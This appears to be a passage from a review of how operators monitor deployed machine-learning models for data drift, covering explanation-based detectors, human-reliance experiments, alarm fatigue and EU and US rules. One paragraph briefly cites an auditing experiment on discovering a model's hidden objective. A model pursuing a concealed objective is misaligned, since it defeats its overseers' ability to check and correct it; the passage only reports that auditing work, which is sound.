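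Explanations can still help someone who has other knowledge. Suppose a loan officer learns from an explanation that the model approves people mainly because they have a steady salary, and also knows that the town's main employer will close in the spring. Together, these facts suggest that the model will soon approve people who cannot repay. The officer can raise the matter before any borrower defaults.

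The explanation shows how the model uses the application form, and the officer supplies the hidden context, which is the state of the employer. If the model relied mainly on savings, the closure might do less harm, because people can make payments from savings after they lose a job. The explanation therefore helps the officer judge which events outside the lender's records matter to this model.

This forecast could be wrong, since the workers might quickly find other jobs. The officer would still need early evidence, such as missed first payments, to confirm it. An explanation may not be necessary, because a list of the model's inputs and a note that all the training loans date from years when the employer was hiring would support the same warning.

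Explanations are more useful than such a list when a model has many inputs and only a few matter, but they help less when importance is spread across many inputs. In the fraud model that Ozechi explained, the five most important inputs together carried only about 18% of the total importance. An officer would find it hard to connect that explanation with any event in the news.

Many organisations already depend on people's outside knowledge. In five of the seven focus groups, Leest and colleagues found that teams relied on informal judgement to notice wrong outputs. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant. These findings do not show how often their judgement is right.

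### Explanation Shift

Some researchers have used explanations to monitor models automatically. An early example is *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023). As in the detector D3, a second classifier is trained to distinguish old cases from new ones, but it uses their Shapley values instead of their inputs. If the classifier can distinguish them, the model is using its inputs differently, and the classifier's weights indicate which inputs are responsible.

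In one experiment, the researchers raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input separately detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same test on the Shapley values did (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷). In another experiment, they shifted an input unrelated to the outcome. The test on the inputs detected the shift, but the explanations and predictions showed no significant change.

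They also tried the method on US census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, explanations for California were the most similar to the original ones, and those for Puerto Rico differed most. Citizenship status contributed most to Puerto Rico's difference.

The comparison with tests on single inputs was unfair, because those tests cannot detect a change in the correlation between inputs. In the researchers' comparison, methods that examined the inputs jointly also detected the change, though they reacted to the irrelevant input as well. Shapley values contain no information beyond the model and its inputs, but they give more weight to changes that affect the model's behaviour, which can reduce false alarms.

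The same filtering can also hide a useful warning. Suppose the application form does record the town, but all the training loans came from Northtown. The model could learn nothing from an input that never varied, so the town's Shapley value would be zero. If the lender then moved to Southtown, a count of applications by town would reveal the move immediately, but monitoring the explanations would not.

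Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that without outcomes their method can neither detect concept drift nor predict how much accuracy has fallen.

### Locating and explaining drift

Later work has moved from explaining a model's predictions to explaining the drift itself. In a 2024 survey, Hinder and colleagues distinguish five questions: whether drift has occurred, when, how much, where in the data, and what changed. Finding where drift occurred identifies the affected cases, so an operator could discard only the old records that no longer apply.

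Identifying which data points are affected by drift is difficult even with simple data. Hinder and colleagues generated points spread evenly over a square, moved the square slightly, and asked three methods to identify the points outside the overlap. The oldest did little better than guessing, and the second rarely exceeded an AUROC of 0.6. The third, which used random forests, did best, but it did much worse when the drift involved combinations of inputs instead of single ones. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) add in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* that methods which test small regions of the data one by one tend to fail on complex data such as images, and propose an alternative.

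Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, describe what changed by training a classifier to tell whether a record comes from before or after the drift, then applying ordinary explanation methods to that classifier rather than to the model in use. Such a classifier could learn nothing about the slump from application forms alone. But if the lender trained it on equal numbers of old and new records that included outcomes, the probability that a record came from after the slump would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, for a type A borrower who defaulted, 31% for a type A borrower who repaid, and 50% for any type B borrower. An explanation of this classifier would show that the drift consisted of more defaults among type A borrowers.

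The method of Singh and colleagues, called SHIFT, starts from the loss in accuracy. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error on input x under the old conditions and Z₁(x) its expected error under the new ones. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and the new mix of inputs. The total change in error then splits into two parts:

E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Suppose the lender's advertising campaign and the slump happen together, so that type A falls to 20% of applicants and only 40% of type A applicants repay. The error rate then rises from 20% to 36%. The new mix of applicants alone would have raised it to 26%, so six of the 16 percentage points come from covariate shift and ten from concept drift.

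SHIFT makes this comparison within subgroups and then looks for a few inputs that could account for the change. When the readmission model moved between hospitals, the method flagged the number of earlier emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this figure from their records differently. After they corrected it, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. SHIFT identified which input to check, but the researchers needed the records of the data processing to find the fault.

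In a second case, they moved a model that predicts public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating it only for the affected group and the inputs that SHIFT flagged gave an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it for everyone. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. SHIFT also requires outcome data from both states. In a simulation where P(Y|X) changed for one subgroup, it detected the change only 56% of the time.

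Other methods make different assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for a small set of inputs responsible for a shift and assumes that the rest of the data keeps the same relation to those inputs and the outcome. *ShapShift* (2026) explains why a model's predictions have changed, but not why they have become wrong. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) uses a diagram of causes. If a variable changes while its direct causes stay the same, either a hidden factor is affecting it or the process that produces it has changed, for example because a program failed and left blanks in the data. Komnick and colleagues likewise try to isolate the causally relevant inputs, so that engineers know where to intervene.

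Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, compare explanations from before and after retraining. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would reverse the prediction, such as a higher income that would turn a refusal into an approval. Stępka and Stefanowski look for changes that work for whole groups of cases. In one test on artificial data, a group of cases vanished, but the old and new models made almost the same predictions, which indicated that only the inputs had shifted. A change in the right answers would make the models disagree. The method can therefore reflect real concept drift, but only because the new model has learned from new outcomes. The researchers replaced their first technique because different random starting values led to very different explanations.

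### Explanations that do not fit the model

Premise 4 also assumes that the information is correct. Explanations simplify how a model works, and one that is accurate on familiar data may be inaccurate after a shift.

In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues trained a network to recognise men in photographs, left out all pictures of men with earrings, and then tested it on those pictures. Accuracy fell from 98% to 89%. They summarised the network in 20 short rules, which matched the network's output on about 90% of ordinary pictures. The four rules that apply to people with earrings all class the person as not male, which correctly identifies earrings as the source of the problem. But the rules would misclassify every man with earrings, while the network still recognised 89% of them.

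Those rules also depended on people labelling the earrings in each picture. When the researchers used software to find the earrings instead, its accuracy on the drifted pictures was zero. They attribute this to the small size of men's earrings. Another likely reason is that the software was trained on the same pictures as the network, so the drift it was supposed to explain made it fail too.

Explanations can also become outdated when a model is replaced. Ozechi took the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest, set them to typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. A large change means those inputs did drive the score. Explanations from the old model were still relevant to its retrained successors but consistently less accurate than fresh ones. An explanation should therefore carry the version number of the model it describes.

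A supplier may also choose which explanation to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as departing from a procedure for generating and selecting explanations that was fixed in advance. For example, a refused applicant might have been approved with a higher salary or with more savings, and a supplier that wanted to play down the model's reliance on salary could mention only the savings. Explanations can also mislead by mistake. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a programming error that reversed the direction of every explanation from LIME, a widely used method. The researchers caught it during development and added an automatic check.

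The bracket experiment offers some hope for a deeper kind of explanation. Li and colleagues examined the networks' internal components while they processed familiar strings. Networks with a component that tracked the nesting were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Examining the components therefore helped predict a difference that the first test had not revealed.

However, switching off one kind of tracking component made networks better at applying the nesting rule, so the component was a sign of the rule and not its cause. To learn what the signs meant, the researchers also needed many networks whose behaviour on new strings they had already observed. A lender with one model and no records from a slump has no comparable evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current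 methods.

### Whether watching outcomes is enough

A rival view is that operators should judge a model by its results and need not understand it. Outcomes reveal pure concept drift, which explanations do not. Operators can also check outcomes for any model, however complex, without relying on the supplier's honesty. Researchers at the University of Michigan, for example, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient records and found that the model performed worse than advertised.

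Those records are a kind of transparency, so the disagreement is about whether an operator needs anything else. Timing is one reason they might. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with systems where people and AI share control, notes that detectors based on error rates have to wait for errors to build up, and that they show drift has occurred but not where it began. Leest and colleagues also heard of obstacles to recording outcomes at all in four of the seven focus groups, such as long delays or a product with no way for customers to give feedback. Even teams with good business figures found it hard to tell how much of a change the model had caused.

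The other reason is that an operator has to choose a remedy. Outcomes alone would have shown only that the readmission model was less accurate at the second hospital, and a team might then have retrained the model and left the faulty count of emergency visits in place. But the researchers found the fault without an explanation of any prediction, using outcomes, a statistical comparison and knowledge of how each hospital had prepared its data.

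Outcome monitoring is probably enough where results arrive quickly, cover all cases and reveal problems that are easy to fix, as with a forecast that engineers can check and retrain every month. The lender's results arrive late, it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and each month of delay means more bad loans. It therefore has a strong case for demanding training details and version records, but a weaker one for demanding an explanation of every decision.

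### Costs of disclosure

Transparency can reduce accuracy if it means choosing a simpler model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports an AUROC of 0.917 for the most accurate opaque model and 0.900 for a model that people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The gap is small, but it comes from one set of experiments and could be larger elsewhere.

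Disclosure can also cause drift. If the lender publishes that open credit lines raise the risk score, applicants may close them without becoming more likely to repay, as in the model of Perdomo and colleagues. The danger is greater with fraud, because criminals have more to gain from learning what a detector looks for. These risks are a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from the lender's own staff, who can keep them confidential.

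Explanations can also reveal a supplier's trade secrets. In a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is a(x − μ), where a is the input's weight in the model and μ is its average. Anyone with the explanations for two applicants who differ in that input can solve for both a and μ. A competitor who did this for every input could copy the whole model. Complex models are harder to copy, but each explanation still reveals something about them.

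The threat to privacy comes mainly from training data, which may include records of people's loans or illnesses. An operator seldom needs individual records to anticipate drift. It is usually enough to know which places and dates the data cover, how the outcome is defined, and how many cases are in each large group. Even a summary can identify someone in a very small group, such as the only patient with a rare disease at a rural hospital, so the developer may have to merge such groups. Version numbers and update dates contain no personal data and reveal little about how a model works.

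## Whether human operators can recognise drift

The argument for transparency depends on operators being able to use the information they receive, and experiments only partly support this assumption. People who can see how a model works often fail to correct its mistakes, although a simple warning about an unusual case can help. In companies, drift alarms often go to engineers who know too little about the business to judge what has changed.

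### Single cases and aggregate figures

Some operators, such as loan officers and doctors, judge single cases with a model's advice. Others, such as engineers and risk managers, watch figures for thousands of cases, where drift can be obvious even when it is invisible in single cases.

Suppose type A's repayment rate falls from 90% to 80% and the lender learns each outcome immediately. A loan officer with 20 type A borrowers would expect two defaults at the old rate and four at the new one. But there is a 13% chance of four or more defaults at the old rate, and a 41% chance of three or fewer at the new one, so the officer could not reliably tell that the rate had changed. The head office, with 500 such borrowers a month, would see defaults rise from about 50 to about 100, a gap of more than seven standard errors.

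Other problems are easier to notice in single cases. One absurd prediction hardly affects an average, but a person reading the file may spot it. A loan officer who talks to applicants may hear that an employer is closing long before any defaults appear in the head office's figures. People who handle single cases sometimes also notice a change in the totals because it affects their workload, as nurses at the University of Michigan did when sepsis alerts multiplied in 2020.

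In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) worked on visual displays for comparing large sets of images, because images are hard to summarise in a table. Automated techniques can detect a covariate shift, but the displays were meant to let people see its extent as well.

### Visible formulas and unusual cases

Most controlled experiments have tested how people judge single cases. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes if they can see how it works. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model that used either two or eight details of each apartment, and only some of them could see its formula. Everyone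 with a model saw the same predictions, and a separate group had no model. Participants practised on 10 apartments, learning the real price each time, and then estimated 12 more.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations judging by the reported test statistics, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

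Seeing a model's two-input formula helped people predict its answers. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who hadn't seen the formula, even though following the model exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

| Experiment | Participants | Main difference | Correction of the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse when people saw the formula |
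| 2 | 750 | Typical US prices | Worse when people saw the formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | People who saw the formula did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a note pointing out unusual apartments | Worse when people saw the formula, but the gap almost disappeared with the note |

The last two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. Those who had already thought about the apartment, or who read a note about its odd layout, were less likely to overlook the problem.

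Any model, whether its workings were visible or hidden, could also shift people's estimates towards its own. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had a model estimated the price more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people who had no model. A person who reviews a model's advice is therefore not an independent check on it. Asking for the person's own judgement first may help, as it seems to have done in the third experiment.

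A warning about unusual cases is also a form of transparency, and here it was more useful than the formula. Such a warning could help operators recognise covariate shift, but not concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because then there is nothing unusual to flag.

The participants were not professionals, and little depended on their answers, but professionals can also miss a model's faults. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy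 fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could have been due to chance. These models were faulty from the start and had not drifted, but a clinician who cannot recognise a built-in fault from such images is unlikely to recognise one that develops later.

### Relying on a model after the data have shifted

Experiments on human reliance on AI usually test the model under conditions that favour it. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) pointed out in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that researchers typically split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so the test cases resemble the ones the model learned from. In such experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but seldom better than the AI alone. People have more chance to improve on the AI's performance when cases differ from its training data,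 provided they notice that the model has become less reliable.

Chiang and Yin (2021) tested this in *You'd Better Stop!*, a randomised experiment on covariate shift. People relied on the model more for unfamiliar data than for familiar data, when they should have relied on it less. Telling them that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help. In the apartment experiments, too, a short, direct warning helped more than additional detail.

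Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations. Participants found the AI more useful with these explanations, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases. An operator's favourable opinion of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

People can also misread a model's uncertainty. In the experiments in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), participants saw a model's predictions as ranges of possible values with their probabilities. Seeing these ranges brought their answers closer to the model's, whether the ranges were narrow or wide. Wide ranges apparently made the predictions more persuasive, although they should normally make people less willing to follow them. The effect may depend on how much people know about the subject and about machine learning.

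Trust also depends on a model's past record. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust varied with both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Relying on observed accuracy is sensible if the observations are recent, but a lender that waits a year for outcomes sees only last year's accuracy. If a slump has since made the model less accurate, the lender may trust it too much.

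When people get little feedback on a model's performance, they rely on other signs. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports that one such sign is how often the model agrees with them. Agreement is a weak sign of accuracy when conditions have changed. A loan officer who learned the job in the same good years that produced the training data will probably rate steady earners as safe borrowers, as the model does, and both will be wrong after a slump.

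Simply teaching people to distrust models does not solve the problem either. Suppose the lender's officers are right 75% of the time on their own, while the model is right 80% of the time normally and 55% during a slump. The table gives average accuracy over a year.

| What the officers do | Slump lasts one month | Slump lasts four months |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 77.9% | 71.7% |
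| Never follow the model | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ignore the model only during the slump | 79.6% | 78.3% |

Always distrusting the model is better than always trusting it only if the slump lasts more than a fifth of the year. Recognising the slump is better than either, but the experiments give little reason to think officers could do so from the applications and the model's explanations.

These experiments are several years old, and none involved a present-day language model. People may react differently to a fluent written explanation than to a formula or a highlighted X-ray. The written explanation could be easier to follow, but it could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

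### Who receives an alarm

People who watch aggregate figures have better evidence of drift, but responsibility for monitoring is often divided. In the focus groups that Leest and colleagues held in 2025, data engineers typically checked the tables of source data, machine learning teams watched the distribution of predictions, and business analysts watched the decisions that followed, so each group could see only part of a problem. One team noticed that its model was making far fewer predictions than usual, and only then discovered that another part of the system had stopped supplying one of the inputs.

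In four of the seven groups, participants said alarms were hard to interpret when some parts of the system were not measured. When an alarm concerned the predictions, a team that had not measured the data going into the model could not tell whether the data was faulty or customers had changed. Teams also could not tell whether an alarm about the source data mattered if they had not measured that data's effect on decisions.

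The alarm often goes to an on-call engineer. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* describes how these engineers look after models that other teams built, for uses they may know little about. The analysts who know about a sales campaign or a supply problem may never see the alarm. In the focus groups, teams usually had to ask these analysts why the figures had changed. One participant said the difficulty with such figures is that "they naturally go up or down".

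People who receive many unimportant alarms tend to stop paying attention to them. This alarm fatigue is a particular risk with drift because detectors raise so many false alarms. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners from fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. One imagined being woken at midnight by a drift alarm and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad". Another described an app that people used more at weekends, and asked how a monitor could tell this regular pattern from a real anomaly. The study records practitioners' worries, but it did not measure how many real problems they miss because of fatigue.

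Some teams try to reduce the number of alarms. One focus group treated a shift as important only if several signals moved together, for example if an input had more missing values and the predictions also changed. This should remove many false alarms, but it would also delay or suppress alarms about drift that affects only one signal. Four groups separated their figures by country, type of customer or similar categories. In one case, errors had changed in every category, though in different ways, which suggested a fault inside the system. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the model.

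The practitioners whom Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed wanted monitors to suggest actions and leave decisions such as retraining to people. One team in the focus groups had retrained its model automatically on data from a temporary event, and performance fell when the event ended. Someone who knew the event was temporary could have prevented this, but an engineer without that knowledge would have had no better basis for the decision than the software.

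*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, supports this picture. It covers 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and the rest were mainly practical material such as the websites of monitoring tools. Software did most of the detecting and alerting, while people still did much of the work of choosing thresholds and finding causes. The most common complaint, reported in 31 sources, was that the cause of a problem is hard to find in a system with many connected parts. The table shows how many sources reported each of several other problems and how many offered at least a partial answer.

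| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Poor thresholds and alarm fatigue | 15 | 19 |
| Late or missing outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

The counts suggest a mismatch, though they do not measure how serious each problem is. Many tools offer clearer displays and explanations, but relatively few sources discuss who should respond to an alarm.

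Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only two monitored concept drift as such. Others could also detect it, since monitoring a model's accuracy can reveal harmful concept drift once outcomes are known. A larger weakness is the lack of evidence that monitoring works. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. Controlled studies with users were rare, so there was far more evidence about the technical performance of monitors than about whether they help the people who use them.

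### Recording expert knowledge in advance

If the engineer who receives an alarm lacks the knowledge to interpret it, an organisation could write that knowledge down beforehand. This is the idea behind Expert Monitoring, a method that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2024. Engineers ask colleagues in marketing, product development and other departments which events could break a model. They also search past records for events that coincided with a loss of accuracy. For each event, they record:

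- the model and version that it could affect;
- a description of the event;
- how experts expect the inputs to change, and how sure they are;
- how severe, fast and lasting the drift would be, and whether it might return;
- how likely the event is and, if possible, what to do about it.

An expert might expect a campaign aimed at young people to bring the average age of customers to 18, give or take a year. When a detector finds that the inputs have shifted, the program compares recent data with each recorded event. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an event M given the data D is proportional to

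P(M) × P(D|M)

P(M) is the experts' estimate of how likely the event is, and P(D|M) is how well the event predicts the recent data. The program also calculates a Bayes factor, which is P(D|M) divided by the probability of the same data under the original conditions. It then shows the engineer the best-matching events or carries out the recorded response automatically.

Suppose the lender's experts expect an advertising campaign to cut type A's share of applicants from 50% to 20%, and five of the latest 20 applicants are type A. The Bayes factor is (0.2⁵ × 0.8¹⁵) / 0.5²⁰, so the data are about 12 times as probable under the mix expected from the campaign as under the original mix. The engineer would learn that the likely cause does not invalidate the model's rule and that retraining is unnecessary.

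How well the method works depends on the clues that the experts supply. If they also expect a factory closure to cut type A's share to 20%, the closure has the same Bayes factor of 12, although it would require a very different response. Operators could then tell the two events apart only from the experts' view of which is more likely, or from news from the town. An event that leaves the inputs unchanged would not trigger the comparison. Expert Monitoring therefore doesn't overcome the limits of label-free monitoring, but it can help when different events change the inputs in different ways. In *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, for example, a web shop's own campaign changes the age of its customers, while a rival's campaign changes how many pages young customers visit.

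The evidence for the method comes from simulated events. The program identified events more accurately when the experts' estimates were close to the truth, and a poor estimate did less harm if the expert had marked it as uncertain. Leest and colleagues still planned to test whether real experts could supply good enough estimates and whether engineers would benefit. When they held their focus groups a year later, no participant was using such event models in production, or the written playbooks or causal diagrams that other researchers had proposed.

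Later work widened the idea from single events to the whole setting in which a model runs. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies and classified the background information that monitoring can use. They sorted it by subject (the outside world or the technical system), by type (a current state, a connection between parts or a rule that should hold) and by whether it is recorded formally or informally. A note that a sales campaign starts on Monday is informal information about the state of the outside world. A rule that a customer's age must lie between 0 and 120 is formal, and software can check it.

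One of their examples shows why such a map could be useful. A monitor reports that young customers are suddenly visiting fewer pages of an online shop. A campaign for older customers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, so the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed the data format, and the engineer should repair the data feed. The alarm is the same in all three cases, but campaign dates, error logs and the age of the stored data can help distinguish them.

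The focus groups partly tested this scheme. The scheme covered most of the information that teams used, but Leest and colleagues had to add a category for the outcomes of a model's decisions and proposed merging two others. Participants also used less information about the outside world than the research literature recommends. The best sign that mapping helps is that one team used a chart of its data flows to find a faulty filter quickly. But neither the review nor the focus groups compared how well engineers diagnose the same fault with and without a map.

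## Who must monitor for drift and what they are told

When one organisation builds a model and another runs it, neither may have all the information needed to recognise drift. The developer knows what the training data contained and how the model performed on that data, while the operator knows where the model is used, what has changed there and sometimes what the outcomes were. From December 2027, EU law will require the two to share some of this information. US bank regulators describe good monitoring but do not require it. In 2025, the FDA was still asking manufacturers and hospitals how they monitor their models.

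### What each side knows

Suppose a small lender buys its model from a supplier, and 30% of the first borrowers it approves default. If only 10% of similar borrowers defaulted in the supplier's training data, the default rate has tripled. If the supplier trained the model on riskier borrowers, 30% of whom also defaulted, the rate is the same. The lender has the new figure and the supplier has the old one, so neither can tell alone whether the rate has changed.

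An operator that has used a model for some time can detect some drift without the supplier's help by comparing this year's loan defaults with last year's. But it cannot tell from its own records whether the model ever suited its customers. If it moves to a new town, it also has no earlier year there to compare.

Another advantage for the developer is that it may have many customers. A lender with 20 type A borrowers cannot reliably tell a default rate of 10% from one of 20%. If ten such lenders send their totals to the developer and the rate doubles at all of them, expected defaults among the 200 borrowers rise from 20 to 40, a gap of 4.7 standard errors. The lenders would have to share only counts, not names. But if the rate doubled at just one lender, the expected total would rise only from 20 to 22, which could easily be chance. The developer would then need to hear from that lender about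 the local cause.

The information is even more scattered with general-purpose models. A developer that runs a language model on its own servers receives users' questions but seldom learns whether the answers were right. If an operator downloads the model and runs it, the developer may not see the questions either.

### The NIST review of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined these problems in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people, including developers, operators and academics. (The total given in the report is over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants'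 comments into gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions.

Two of the barriers were the lack of reliable outcome data and the difficulty of detecting drift. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Participants also asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and how far results should depart from it before somebody acts. An operator without the developer's test results would struggle to answer either question.

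Two of the gaps concern transparency. The first is that people who monitor a system often cannot see its training data, its components or how other companies' applications use its outputs. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the one team without access failed. The result suggests that outside testing cannot always replace information about training, although one team's failure is weak evidence and a hidden objective is different from drift.

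The second gap is poor information sharing in both directions. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how customers' products use it unless the customers tell it. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The law can also limit sharing, because usage records may contain personal data that an operator cannot share without consent, and a developer may have promised business customers not to disclose their records.

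The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring. Participants asked who is responsible for repairing a fault and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *New Report*, NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, also lists how to reduce the monitoring burden on users and customers as an open question.

These findings show what practitioners worry about, but not how often each problem occurs. The organisers worked from notes instead of recordings and concentrated on generative AI. But the main complaints match those that Leest and colleagues heard in their focus groups, where most models were of the older, predictive kind.

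### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its monitoring duties on "high-risk" systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer the provider and the operator the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the operator's duties. An operator must:

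- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the developer;
- keep the system's automatic logs, if it controls them, for an appropriate period of at least six months.

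The developer tells the operator what to look for mainly through the instructions for use. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires these instructions to include the expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, information about the training data. The lender can recognise the slump if its instructions recommend comparing defaults with the training figures for each type of applicant. It could follow the instructions exactly and still miss the slump if they recommend only checking that the software is running.

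Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected performance and stop it. The experiments on human judgement give reason to doubt that this will be enough.

If an operator has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. The Act defines risk here in terms of health, safety and fundamental rights. The operator must also report serious incidents immediately. A drop in accuracy alone therefore does not trigger these duties. A hospital whose sepsis model began to miss many more patients would clearly have to act. The lender's case is less clear, because much of the harm from the slump is financial.

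The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also shorter than the delay before some outcomes are known. Solozobov estimated that lenders wait 12 to 36 months to learn the outcome of consumer credit, so an operator that deleted its logs after six months would lose the predictions before it could check them. The Act leaves the operator to judge what period is appropriate, though six months would hardly be appropriate for this purpose. Under separate rules, banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, and meet the monitoring duty by complying with that law's rules on internal governance.

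Another duty concerns changes in the people a system affects. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies, lenders that use credit scoring and some other operators to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must name the groups of people it is likely to affect and update the assessment if they think those groups have changed. A lender might have to update its assessment after an advertising campaign brought in a new kind of applicant, even if its model was as accurate as before for each type of applicant.

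Under Article 72, developers must also collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including data that operators may supply. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for developers' monitoring plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement to give developers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

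The same amendment postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also softened the general duty to train staff, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An unaltered model therefore remains exempt even if concept drift has made it inaccurate. Redesigning the model to correct the problem could end the exemption, so a developer might have a reason to leave it alone.

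### When the operator becomes responsible

Under Article 25 of the Act, an operator takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an online shop that started using its customer-service language model to rank job applicants would count as the provider of the new system.

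In that case, the original developer must give the new provider technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But it doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. A shop that ignored this condition would have the most demanding duties but no right to the information it needed to meet them. The exception protects developers from responsibility for uses they ruled out, which also gives them a reason to rule out as many uses as they can.

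If the supplier intended its model for consumer lending in general, the lender that moves from Northtown to Southtown is still using it for that purpose and has not modified it, so the supplier would probably remain the provider, even though the move turned a good model into a bad one. The lender must still ensure that its input data are representative enough, but it can judge this properly only if it knows where the training loans came from.

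### US medical devices

The FDA assesses many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency first considered a new form of approval for algorithms that adapt, and later turned to recommendations covering a device's whole life. A central tool is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In this plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

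This makes it easier to respond to drift that the manufacturer expected. The maker of an AI system for mammograms could plan to recalibrate it whenever a scanner's software changed. But the plans are optional, and they govern changes to the device, so a plan to recalibrate does not help if nobody notices that the scanner's software has changed.

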